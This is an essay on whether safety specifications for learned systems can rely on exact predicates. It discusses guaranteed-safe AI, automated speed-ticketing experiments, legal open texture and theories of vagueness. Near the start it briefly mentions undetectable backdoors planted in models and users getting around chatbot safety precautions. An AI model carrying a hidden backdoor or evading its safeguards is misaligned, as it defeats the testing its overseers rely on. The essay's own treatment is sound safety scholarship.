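# Can formal safety specifications for learned systems use exact predicates?

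## Specifications, predicates and what makes a predicate exact

A formal safety specification is a statement, in mathematics or logic, of the properties a system must have to count as safe. Engineers write these specifications for aircraft controllers, computer chips and medical device software, and use them to prove that a design never does certain things. Researchers now want to do the same for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Most learned systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, using numbers set by training, often millions or billions of them.

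A specification consists of predicates, which are conditions that are true or false of a case, such as "the speed is above 50 km/h" or "this output is harmful". A machine can check the first by comparing the speed with 50, but it has no comparably simple way to check the second. Much of what people want from a safe AI system looks more like the condition about harm, so whether anyone can prove a learned system safe depends heavily on whether the predicates in its safety specification can be exact.

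### Proof and testing

Testing means running a system on some inputs and looking at the results. Formal verification means proving that the system, or a model of it, meets its specification for every input that the specification covers. Suppose a program should brake whenever an obstacle is at most 20 metres away, but the programmer has typed "less than 20" by mistake. The program fails only at exactly 20 metres, so a tester who tries 5, 12, 19 and 30 metres sees four correct results. A proof that the program is correct has to cover every distance, so an attempt to prove it fails at 20 metres.

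When the input is a camera image instead of a single number, testers can cover almost none of the possible inputs. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible values, a number with more than four million digits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users still found ways around its safety precautions within a day. It also cites a theoretical result that someone could plant a backdoor in a model that testers would find cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the input that triggers it.

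Statistics can help to a limited extent. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still have about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The inference also holds only while driving conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make the earlier test results a less reliable guide to future failures.

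A proof does not depend on which inputs a tester chose, but it requires a mathematical description of everything it refers to, including anything in the world outside the program.

### A guarantee in three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which they build from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

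Without a world model, a verifier can establish only facts about inputs and outputs, such as "for every image in this set, the network outputs *brake*". People care whether the car stops before it reaches the child, and a proof of that has to account for the tyres, the weight of the car and the wet road. A chatbot's outputs are even further removed from the outcomes people care about, because whether a piece of advice does harm depends on who follows it and what else is going on in that person's life.

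The definition sets requirements for each component. The specification should encode how much risk a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier may deliver a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges with more computing time. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, include too many effects rather than too few.

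The obvious objection to that last demand is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty, and they give a simple calculation. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and someone has proved a policy safe for $n$ steps. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but under 14 per cent over 2,000, so even a flawless proof can give poor assurance about the real world.

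The paper also replies that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. This seems right, and it applies to the specification too, since people can criticise a written definition of harm in a way they can't criticise an unwritten one. But a written definition can still be a bad one, and the paper concedes that "harm" is a vague predicate, with cases where people dispute whether anyone was harmed.

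### One specification written out

Consider a rule for an automatic brake: whenever an obstacle is within $d$ metres of the car, the brake command goes out within $t$ seconds. In symbols:

$$\forall \tau\, \forall x\, \big[\, \mathrm{Obstacle}(x) \wedge \mathrm{dist}(x,\tau) \le d \;\rightarrow\; \exists \tau' \,(\tau \le \tau' \le \tau + t \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Brake}(\tau'))\,\big]$$

Here $\forall$ means "for every", $\exists$ means "there is", $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula means that for every moment $\tau$ and every thing $x$, if $x$ is an obstacle and its distance from the car at $\tau$ is at most $d$, then there is a moment $\tau'$, no earlier than $\tau$ and no more than $t$ seconds after it, at which the brake command goes out. If $t$ is 0.2 seconds, a car moving at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres before the deadline.

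The formula contains four predicates. $\mathrm{Brake}(\tau')$ is true when a particular signal is on a particular wire, which an engineer can check. The condition $\tau \le \tau' \le \tau + t$ compares clock times. The condition $\mathrm{dist}(x,\tau) \le d$ compares a distance with a number, and is as accurate as the distance sensor. The fourth predicate is $\mathrm{Obstacle}(x)$. A child and a parked lorry are obstacles, a plastic bag in the wind probably isn't, and it is unclear whether a pigeon is. In practice a neural network makes this decision from camera images, and nobody has a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels that could be used to prove the network right. $\mathrm{Obstacle}(x)$ looks as exact as the other three predicates, which is one reason to check each predicate in a formula before trusting it.

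This specification would be flawed even with exact predicates. It would require a car parked one metre from a garage wall to keep issuing brake commands, and a car that braked permanently and never moved would satisfy it. Someone has to notice such problems and add further conditions, and a proof that the car satisfies the formula does not help with that.

### Three conditions for exactness

People who call a predicate "exact" may have any of several properties in mind. Three of them matter for a specification, and an exact predicate, in the sense used from here on, has all three:

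- a sharp boundary, so that every case falls on one side or the other, whether or not anyone can tell which;
- a procedure that finishes on every case and returns the right answer;
- a measurement on which independent checkers agree, so that two people who examine the same case feed the same facts into the procedure.

A predicate can have a sharp boundary even when no procedure can decide every case. One example is "this computer program will eventually stop". Every program either stops or runs for ever, but no procedure can determine which for all programs, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program stops. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D stops, D loops for ever, and if H predicts that D loops, D stops. H is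 wrong about D in both cases, so no such H can exist.

A procedure can also return a verdict in every case when there is no sharp boundary for it to find. Suppose a film board votes on which films are suitable for young children. Every film gets a verdict, which settles the matter for cinemas, but the idea of suitability doesn't fix where the line falls. A different board, or the same board on another day, might have voted the other way, and in borderline cases there is no right answer independent of the vote.

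People can agree on a measurement and still lack a boundary. Ten people with a tape measure will all report that a man is 178 centimetres tall, but they may still be unable to settle whether he is tall. Even a boundary and a procedure together don't guarantee agreement. "The number of grains in this lorryload of sand is even" is true or false, and counting would settle it, but two teams that each counted billions of grains would probably not reach the same total.

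Every physical threshold has a mild form of the sand problem. If a car is doing 50.3 km/h where the limit is 50, and radar guns are accurate to within 1 km/h, one gun may show 49.8 and another 51. With an error of at most $e$, two guns can disagree about a violation only when the true speed is within $e$ of the limit, so better instruments shrink this range but don't eliminate it. The usual fix is to define the predicate by a reading, such as "the certified device returned a figure above 50". That predicate is exact, but it slightly changes the subject, from the car to the device.

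Sometimes the change of subject is large. In baseball, a pitch that the batter lets go by is a strike if it passes through the strike zone. The rulebook defines this zone geometrically, by the width of home plate and by two heights on the batter's body when he is prepared to swing: the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, and a point just below the kneecap. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) follows Major League Baseball's attempt to automate the strike zone with twelve high-speed cameras. The attempt took seven years, and the zone that the system enforced in its 2025 trials differed from the one in the rulebook. This was partly because the rulebook also makes the umpire the final arbiter, so the rule in use had always been a mixture of the text and the umpires' habits.

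Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. That may be acceptable in baseball, but it would be odd in a safety specification, because if the detector's output defined "obstacle", the detector could by definition never miss one.

### The speed limit

Speed limits seem to be an easier case. The boundary is sharp, checking it means comparing two numbers, and the measurement is accurate enough for courts. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", a paper presented at the 2013 We Robot conference on robotics and law and later published as a chapter of *Robot Law*.

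The researchers took speed data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute and created a realistic data set of the speed limits along the way by hand. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that 52 programmers took part. They were third-year computer science students at the academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Working alone, each had two weeks to write a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

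The students worked in three groups. The first was told to implement "the letter of the law". The second appears to have worked from the law's intent, which, according to Robohub, tolerates minor infractions that the letter does not. The third had an oral briefing and a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had both reviewed.

The students all had the same speeds and the same limits, but the number of tickets their programs issued ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog. Some students, particularly in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

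The programmers disagreed because "speed above the limit" is true or false of a moment, while a ticket is for an offence, which takes up a stretch of driving. The researchers had given them the measurements, and they can't have had much trouble comparing a speed with the limit. A police officer with a radar gun gets one reading and writes one ticket, so people who drafted speed laws with officers in mind didn't need to explain how to get from moments to offences. A programmer with an hour of continuous data has to decide which moments make up a single offence.

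In a toy example, the speed limit is 50 km/h and a sensor records the speed once a second, giving readings of 49, 51, 52, 50, 51, 53, 49, 56, 57 and 49.

| How the programmer counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 50 is an offence | 6 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 50 is one offence | 3 |
| The same, with only every other reading recorded, from the first | 2 |
| Each unbroken run, all readings, with a tolerance of 5 km/h | 1 |
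| Each unbroken run, all readings, with a tolerance of 10 km/h | 0 |

All five programs are deterministic, and each applies the posted limit in a way that a reasonable person could defend. They differ in their sampling rate, their tolerance and what they count as one offence. The researchers also asked whether the time spent above the limit should affect how serious the offence is.

Police in the United States commonly let drivers go five to ten miles per hour over the limit, Ars Technica notes. The experiment also found a physical reason for some tolerance, since the Prius went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later article by the same four authors, mentions that red-light cameras often have a tolerance too, a grace period that someone has set at 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after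 the light changes.

None of the student programmers in the experiment had legal training, which may partly explain why their programs diverged, but it does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which legally trained people translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act into code, and their translations also diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Shay and her co-authors likewise recommended settling the open choices beforehand, with a software specification, rigorous testing, and decisions by someone with actual authority to make rules.

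The choice between readings can have higher stakes than a traffic fine. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied every reading of Italy's electoral law that an algorithm could admissibly follow to the complete data of the 2022 general election. It found that competing readings elect different deputies, and it traced each affected seat to a named person. The paper also describes an electronic count in New South Wales where the official specification's prose contradicted its pseudocode. The certified software followed the defective reading, and a council seat changed hands.

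*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) cites the speeding experiment as evidence that real-world conditions aggravate goal misspecification, the gap between the goal someone states for a machine and the goal they had in mind. That diagnosis isn't quite right, because the speed limit was stated correctly but incompletely, and each programmer completed it differently.

Unfinished statements can be completed, and translating them into code is a good way to find the gaps. One group of researchers designed Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into executable code, and in separate work compiled the French tax code into a verified program. Others have had language models formalise provisions of EU law, then used a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, to find inputs on which the formalisations disagree. Whoever has the authority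 can then decide those cases. However, *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), which takes many of its examples from European traffic regulations, finds that numerical rules can have wild mathematical consequences, some of which could have gone unnoticed even if the legislator had written in pseudocode.

### The case for exactness

The first reason to want exact predicates, despite the work they take, is that proofs depend on them. A verifier derives conclusions from definitions, so it can derive little about $\mathrm{Obstacle}(x)$ if that predicate has no definition. An engineer can still prove that the car brakes whenever the detector reports an obstacle. That proof is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the detector is right.

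Exact predicates also let outsiders check the result. An auditor with the specification, the world model and the certificate can repeat the check without trusting the developer. If a predicate depends on the developer's judgement, the auditor can only find out whether she agrees with that judgement. Shay and her co-authors had a similar aim when they called for an organisation to set standards for automated enforcement, and for code that anyone could examine.

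An exact rule also gives drivers advance notice. If they know the limit, the tolerance and the unit of offence, they know before they set out how the rule will apply to them. But the rule-maker has to decide everything early. With automated enforcement, Hartzog told Ars Technica, all of the enforcement has to be put in place before the law takes effect, and "you have to be able to predict different circumstances".

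Hartzog and colleagues think this drawback is often too serious to accept. They argue that legislators wrote many laws expecting officers and judges to be lenient, so perfect enforcement by a machine would produce results the legislators never intended. They want to keep human discretion somewhere in the process whenever another part of it is automated. The students in the experiment seem to have shared this concern. When asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she would agree only if she could build in a secret exception for herself. Baseball players and coaches have similar reservations. In a 2024 league survey, 8 per cent of them wanted full automation, and 54 per cent preferred human calls with a right of appeal to the machine.

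This objection to exact safety specifications is weaker than it looks. Leniency is valuable because tickets punish people, and there is no such reason to be lenient with a brake controller. Hartzog's remark about prediction is still relevant, because whoever writes an exact specification has to foresee the circumstances in which it will apply, and there are a great many of them for a system that works in the open world.

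The remaining reason concerns what a claim of safety means. David Manheim, who writes on AI risk, compares AI systems with a metal rod, for which an engineer can name a load that the rod must bear to be safe. He accepts that nobody has so clear an idea of what would make an AI system unsafe, and concludes that until somebody does, nobody can claim that these systems are safe. He doesn't think complexity excuses this, since cars are far more complex than rods and still have clear safety standards for their design. He suggests that when people call an AI system safe, they often mean only that nobody has convinced them that it will fail and hurt someone.

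An exact predicate would let evidence refute the claim, but Manheim's argument requires only a stated failure condition that some possible observation would clearly meet. Such a condition can still leave other cases in doubt. Manheim acknowledges that a vague description of what counts as unsafe supports only a vague idea of safety, but he would prefer even that to the current situation.

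## Vague concepts and the argument against exact predicates

Suppose a company wants to prove that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example to show how hard it is to write a specification for a system that works in open-ended settings. The company would have to model what the advice does to each person who follows it. It could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way of reading beliefs out of a neural network. Both requirements also rely on harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues call "a vague predicate". They expect similar trouble with requirements that an AI system never lie or always follow instructions.

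Vagueness might be a much more serious difficulty than the others it is grouped with. A vague predicate like "harmful" seems to have no sharp boundary, while an exact predicate has one, so perhaps no exact predicate can match what people mean by "harmful".

### Borderline cases and the sorites series

A vague predicate has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A man who is 178 centimetres tall is a borderline case of "tall", and measuring him again won't settle whether the word applies. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1902 that this uncertainty comes from the speaker's unsettled habits of language, not from the interpreter's ignorance.

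Small steps can lead from clear cases on one side to clear cases on the other. Suppose a smoker of fifty tells the chatbot that she has had a cough since yesterday but otherwise feels well, and asks how long she should leave it before she sees a doctor. Advice to wait one day is not harmful. Advice to wait 1,000 days is, because a cough that lasts for months can be a sign of lung cancer, which doctors treat more successfully when they find it early. But a single extra day doesn't seem enough to turn harmless advice into harmful advice. Let $H(n)$ mean "advice to wait $n$ days is harmful". Then:

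- $\neg H(1)$: advice to wait one day is not harmful.
- For every $n$, if $\neg H(n)$, then $\neg H(n+1)$: one more day never makes the difference.
- Therefore $\neg H(1000)$: advice to wait 1,000 days is not harmful.

Philosophers call this a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap, because an ancient version removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time. The conclusion follows from the premises by 999 applications of one of the simplest rules in logic, but it is false. The premise about one day is obviously true, so the premise about one more day seems to be false. In standard logic, however, denying that premise means accepting a sharp boundary, some number $n$ for which advice to wait $n$ days is harmless and advice to wait $n+1$ days is harmful. Nothing that anyone knows about coughs or about the word "harmful" suggests where that boundary lies.

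Vagueness involves more than the fact that any particular number would look arbitrary. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, points out that arbitrary-looking numbers turn up without vagueness too. Some number of straws will break a camel's back, and whichever number it is will look arbitrary, but someone who kept adding straws would find out. In the cough example, by contrast, suppose researchers had followed millions of patients and knew exactly how much each day of delay added to the risk of death. They could report the risk at 60 days and at 61, but they still couldn't say on which day the advice became harmful.

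Some borderline cases don't lie on a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* opens with the question of whether someone who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him. "Harm" has borderline cases of this kind too. If a chatbot comforts a lonely man so well that he stops calling his friends, it is hard to say whether it has harmed him, and there is no obvious quantity to measure.

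### Ambiguity, generality, context and ignorance

People often call a word vague when it has a different problem that needs a different remedy. To isolate vagueness, Fine invents a predicate, "nice", that is true of numbers above 15 and false of numbers below 13. The definition does not cover 14, and arithmetic cannot settle whether 14 is nice because the word's meaning has a gap there.

In another version, Fine gives "nice" two definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", which makes it ambiguous. A speaker can easily resolve ambiguity by choosing one of the word's existing meanings. For example, a developer who bans "toxic" content can explain that she means abusive language, not information about poisons. She can't settle a borderline case in the same way. "Child" can mean "offspring" or "young person", but a speaker can't make it literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it.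 She can stipulate that meaning for some purpose, and people will understand that she has departed from ordinary usage.

A general word can cover many different things and still have a sharp boundary. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases. "Injury" covers burns and fractures, but that variety alone doesn't make it vague.

Context often changes what a word applies to. Advice to run ten kilometres is harmless for a marathon runner and probably harmful for someone who had a heart attack last week. A drafter can write the context into the predicate, but this doesn't remove the borderline cases. The cough series had many borderline cases even though it was about one woman with one cough.

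Ignorance is harder to tell apart from vagueness, because someone facing a borderline case also feels that she doesn't know the answer. The encyclopedia separates cases that are borderline only relative to a method of inquiry from cases that no method could settle. Some murder cases were inconclusive because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. Similarly, a snake's tail starts where its rib cage ends, though the question of where it starts sounds unanswerable. A drafter who dismisses "dangerous capability" as vague may therefore be giving up on a question that better measurement would at least partly settle.

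### Borderline cases of "borderline"

Giving the borderline cases in the cough series their own category is sensible, but the program then needs two sharp boundaries instead of one. Under this design, the chatbot may give clearly harmless advice, may not give clearly harmful advice, and must refer everything in between to a nurse. The program therefore needs a last day on which the advice is clearly harmless, and that day is no easier to find than the first day on which the advice is harmful.

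Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness: "borderline" has borderline cases of its own. Fine expresses it with an operator $D$, for "definitely". A sentence $A$ is indefinite, written $IA$, if neither it nor its negation is definitely true:

$$IA \;=\; \neg DA \,\wedge\, \neg D\neg A$$

If Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man, "Herbert is bald" is indefinite. James has slightly fewer hairs, and it may be unclear whether he is a borderline case or bald. If so, $IIA$ is true, where $A$ is "James is bald" and $I$ means "it is indefinite whether", and the levels of indefiniteness have no obvious end. Adding a fourth or fifth category to "bald", "borderline" and "not bald" only creates more boundaries, which can be unclear in the same way.

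Several philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. They point out that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that the phrase is meaningful, but people avoid it because repeating "borderline" is confusing. The sceptics' view probably doesn't help the three-category chatbot. Crispin Wright, one of the sceptics, concludes that there are no definite borderline cases at all. Diana Raffman has found some evidence that calling a case borderline is always optional, since a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. If fluent speakers may differ about which cases are borderline, the drafter still has no sharp boundary around the borderline cases to copy.

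### Open texture

A predicate with no borderline cases today can also acquire some later. In 1945, Friedrich Waismann called this open texture, which he described as something like the "possibility of vagueness". Chemical tests and its spectrum seem to define gold precisely, but Waismann asked what people would say about a substance that passed every test for gold and emitted a new kind of radiation. Nobody has decided whether that substance would be gold, because the case has never come up. Fine makes a similar distinction, noting that "bald" would still be vague in a world where every man had either a full head of hair or none.

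A term in a specification can seem clear until a new kind of case arises. Suppose a specification requires a person to approve every bank transfer. "Approve" is clear enough when the person reads a screen and presses a button, but less clear when she has told a software assistant to press the button for her whenever a transfer looks routine.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took up the phrase in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known illustration is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car belongs to the core of settled meaning, where the rule plainly applies. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars belong to what he called the penumbra, where the wording doesn't settle whether the rule applies and a court has to decide. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart and Waismann were describing different things. Waismann's point was about concepts,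 which is clearer in his German phrase *Porosität der Begriffe*, "porosity of concepts", while Hart's was closer to what legal scholars generally mean by vagueness in law.

A drafter faces both problems. If she had the time, she could list cases in Hart's penumbra and decide them in advance, but she can't do that with Waismann's cases because she hasn't thought of them.

### Do readers agree on which terms are open-textured?

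If people could at least agree on which words are hard to formalise, drafters could leave those words to human judgement and formalise the rest. Clement Guitton and colleagues tested whether people agree on this in legal texts in *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024). They used "open texture" more broadly than Waismann did, to cover ambiguity and contested concepts such as justice as well as vagueness, because any of these makes a law harder to turn into code.

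Twenty law students from Maastricht University took part in the main experiment, working in pairs. Each student read about 5,000 words from four European texts: the General Data Protection Regulation, the directive on data protection in law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. In one round, the students flagged open-textured words on their own, using four questions, such as whether a word was value-laden. In a later round, they saw the words their partners had flagged and said whether they agreed.

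The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs averaged 0.24 when the students worked alone and 0.70 after they saw each other's lists. The researchers take the higher figure as evidence that agreement is possible. To check that students hadn't ticked words at random, they compared the reasons the students gave in the two rounds. This check seems less able to rule out deference, because a student who sees that her partner has flagged "appropriate" may well find a reason to flag it too.

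The students also rated how open-textured each word was, from 1 to 5. On words that both partners had flagged, their ratings differed by an average of 1.1 points in the first round and about 1.3 in the second. The study treats this difference as small, but two people picking ratings at random would differ by only 1.6 points on average. So the students could be brought to agree that a word was open-textured, but they agreed much less on how open-textured it was.

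The measured amount of open texture in a law also depends on how many readers must flag a word for it to count. When both partners had to flag a word independently, the list had 106 words, and 48 per cent of the clauses in the data protection regulation contained at least one of them. When one reader was enough, the list grew to 761 words and the share of clauses to about 75 per cent. The longer list may be more relevant to a lawyer, since a single party can start a dispute about what a word means.

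Higher-order vagueness would lead us to expect roughly this low initial agreement, but careless reading would produce it too. In *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025) have since proposed using large language models to find such terms automatically. This could save a lot of reading, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a correct answer.

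### The argument in four premises

The case against exact safety specifications can now be put as an argument:

1. A proof that a system is safe needs exact predicates.
2. The predicates that matter for safety, such as "harmful", are vague.
3. No exact predicate applies to just the cases that a vague predicate applies to.
4. A specification is adequate only if its predicates apply to just the cases that their concepts apply to.

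So no provable specification is adequate.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to avoid its conclusion has to reject a premise. A provable specification has exact predicates (premise 1), but the concepts it is supposed to express are vague (premise 2). Its predicates therefore don't match those concepts (premise 3), which makes the specification inadequate (premise 4).

Premise 3 looks like the safest of the four, but the argument for it assumes that there is no fact about whether a borderline case is harmful, and philosophers disagree about that. The argument is that an exact predicate such as "advises a wait of more than 60 days" is either true or false of every case, while "harmful" seems to be neither true nor false of borderline cases, so the two can't match. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists three of the most popular theories of vagueness: the epistemic theory, supervaluationism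 and the degree theory of truth. They have different consequences for premise 3 and for what a drafter may do.

### The epistemic theory

The simplest response to the sorites is to accept the sharp boundary. Williamson (1994) defends this view in *Vagueness*. On this view, there is a grain of sand whose removal turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, but nobody can know which grain it is. Vagueness is then a kind of ignorance that investigation can't remove. Williamson (2016), writing for general readers, argues that philosophers don't need to revise logic to cope with vagueness, because standard logic is simple and has served people well, and a statement can be true without anyone knowing that it is.

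Many people find this incredible. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says a defender must make it credible that the sharp cut-offs exist and explain why nobody can find them. He thinks good answers to both would make the theory very competitive, given how unsatisfactory the alternatives were.

Williamson uses a margin for error to explain why we can't find the exact boundary of a vague concept. Suppose the last harmless wait is 63 days, and someone believes that a wait of 63 days is harmless. Her belief is true, but only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. The boundary depends on how a great many speakers use the word "harmful". If they had used it very slightly differently, the boundary would have fallen at 62 days, and she would still have believed that 63 was harmless. She can know that a wait is harmless only if it is some distance short of the boundary, so she can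 never know where the boundary is.

The existence of the cut-offs is harder to defend. Hartry Field denies that a rational man can fear that he has just passed the threshold of old age, and the simplest explanation is that anyone who understands the word "old" knows there is no such threshold. A defender can reply that if a man bets against becoming old on each birthday, he must lose one of the bets, since he was young once and will be old eventually. So he ought to give each birthday some small probability of being the threshold. But this reply assumes that one of the bets must lose, which is more or less what Field disputes.

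If Williamson is right, premise 3 is false, because in the example "advises a wait of more than 63 days" is an exact predicate that applies to just the harmful cases. "Harmful" itself has a sharp boundary, which is the first of the three conditions for exactness, but it fails the condition that some procedure return the right answer in every case. A drafter may write 63 into her specification and use standard logic without worrying about truth-value gaps. She may even be right about 63, but she may not claim to know that she is, however much research she does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who concedes that her ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" has conceded that she doesn't know it is seaworthy.

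### Supervaluationism

Fine thinks the borderline cases have no hidden answer. He considers all the acceptable ways of drawing the boundary, which are called precisifications. A sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Other philosophers call this view supervaluationism.

Suppose every wait of up to 20 days is clearly harmless and every wait of 120 days or more is clearly harmful. A precisification picks a number $N$ from 20 to 119 and counts advice as harmful if the wait is longer than $N$ days. (The sharp ends of this range are a simplification, since higher-order vagueness makes them doubtful.) Advice to wait 10 days is harmless for every $N$, so the sentence "this advice is harmless" is true. Advice to wait 70 days is harmful for some values of $N$ and not for others, so the sentence "this advice is harmful" is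 neither true nor false.

This theory preserves the logical connections between borderline cases. "If a wait of 70 days is harmful, so is a wait of 71" is true because it holds for every $N$. "A wait of 70 days is either harmful or not harmful" is also true, though neither half is true on its own. Fine calls such links penumbral connections, and they are his main reason for preferring the theory. The theory also solves the sorites. The premise that one more day never makes the difference is false, because for each $N$, day $N+1$ makes the difference. That day varies between precisifications, which explains why nobody can name it.

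Premise 3 fares oddly here. On every precisification, some exact predicate matches "harmful", so it is true that an exact predicate matches it. But there is no particular exact predicate that matches on every precisification. With the operator $D$, the difference is one of order:

$$D\,\exists N\,\forall n\,[H(n) \leftrightarrow n > N] \qquad \text{but not} \qquad \exists N\, D\,\forall n\,[H(n) \leftrightarrow n > N]$$

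It is definitely true that some cut-off fits, so the formula on the left is true, but no particular cut-off definitely fits, so the formula on the right is false. Premise 3, taken literally, is therefore false on this theory as well. This is little help to a drafter, who has to write down a particular number.

Critics object that supervaluationists say there is a day on which the advice becomes harmful but, when pressed, deny that they mean there is really a sharp threshold. The encyclopedia discusses this complaint under "ontological honesty". Fine's view does imply that an "or" sentence can be true when none of its parts is true, and that a "there is" sentence can be true when no particular instance makes it true.

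A drafter who does accept it may prove things that hold on every precisification. If she proves that the chatbot never advises waiting more than 20 days, she has proved that this part of its advice is harmless, however anyone sharpens the word "harmless". This condition is sufficient for safety but stricter than the concept requires. She may also pick one precisification, as long as she uses it throughout. Suppose instead that the team that blocks harmful advice sets $N$ at 100 and the team that logs harmless advice sets it at 50. Advice to wait 70 days will then be neither blocked nor logged, although both teams followed a reasonable definition.

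She cannot treat a failure to prove harm as proof of harmlessness. Fine's logic is standard for sentences without $D$ ("definitely"), but adding $D$ changes which inferences are valid. From $A$ one may infer $DA$, since a sentence that is true on every precisification is definitely true. In standard logic one could then infer $\neg A$ from $\neg DA$. That step fails here, because "it isn't definitely harmful" is true of the 70-day advice but "it isn't harmful" is not. An automatic verifier with a "definitely" operator would have to exclude that step.

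### Degrees of truth

Degree theories let a sentence be partly true. The most popular version uses real numbers from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). In the cough example, the degree to which advice is harmful could rise steadily from 0 at 20 days to 1 at 120, so that a wait of 70 days is harmful to degree 0.5. Each step in the middle of the sorites is then nearly true. The usual rule subtracts from 1 any truth lost between the "if" part and the "then" part, so "If a wait of 70 days is harmless, so is a wait of 71" is true to degree 0.99. The argument goes wrong gradually, because a hundred of these small losses take "harmless" from completely true to completely false.

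On this theory, premise 3 is true. "Harmful" comes in degrees, so a predicate that can only be true or false can't match it in intermediate cases. An exact function might, however. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, includes an S-shaped curve for "tall". The curve gives the probability that a man's height exceeds a threshold that varies around 180 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5. A man of 180 centimetres gets 0.5, and a man of 185 gets about 0.84.

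But someone has to choose the curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that a degree theory replaces one artificially sharp line with infinitely many, such as the line between sentences true to degree 0.323483925 and those true to a higher degree. Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The entry also offers the degree theorist a reply. A straight line and a triangle are both poor models of a circle, but polygons become very good ones as they gain sides. This is a fair defence of degrees as a model, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is the correct degree for a wait of 70 days.

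Fine has a different objection, about how degrees of truth combine. The usual rule gives "A and B" the lower of the degrees of A and B. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is plainly false, because nothing can be both. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both sentences combine two indefinite parts, but one is false and the other is indefinite, so no rule based only on the degrees of the parts can get both right.

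The usual rules for combining degrees of truth could cause trouble in a safety system. Suppose a specification divides injuries into minor and serious, and a borderline injury is minor to degree 0.5 and serious to degree 0.5. The rules give "the injury is minor or serious" a degree of 0.5, though every injury is one or the other. An alarm that goes off when that sentence's degree reaches 0.9 would stay silent. A drafter who likes degree theories can still write a graded function and set a threshold on it, which produces an exact predicate. But she should not present the numbers as something she discovered, or combine them by the usual rules when the concepts exclude each other.

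### Carnap's explication

Premise 3 is therefore false on two of the theories and true on one. A weaker version is true on all three: nobody can know that any particular exact predicate applies to just the same cases as a vague predicate. With this premise, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that nobody can know a provable specification to be adequate, which is almost as serious a problem for a company that wants to certify its chatbot.

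Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Vienna Circle, proposed a way to deal with the mismatch. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he described explication, which replaces an inexact concept with an exact one for some purpose. The new concept should be similar to the old one, though it doesn't have to mean the same, and it should be exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allow. His example was "fish". The everyday word once covered more or less any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, because they could state many more general truths about the remaining animals.

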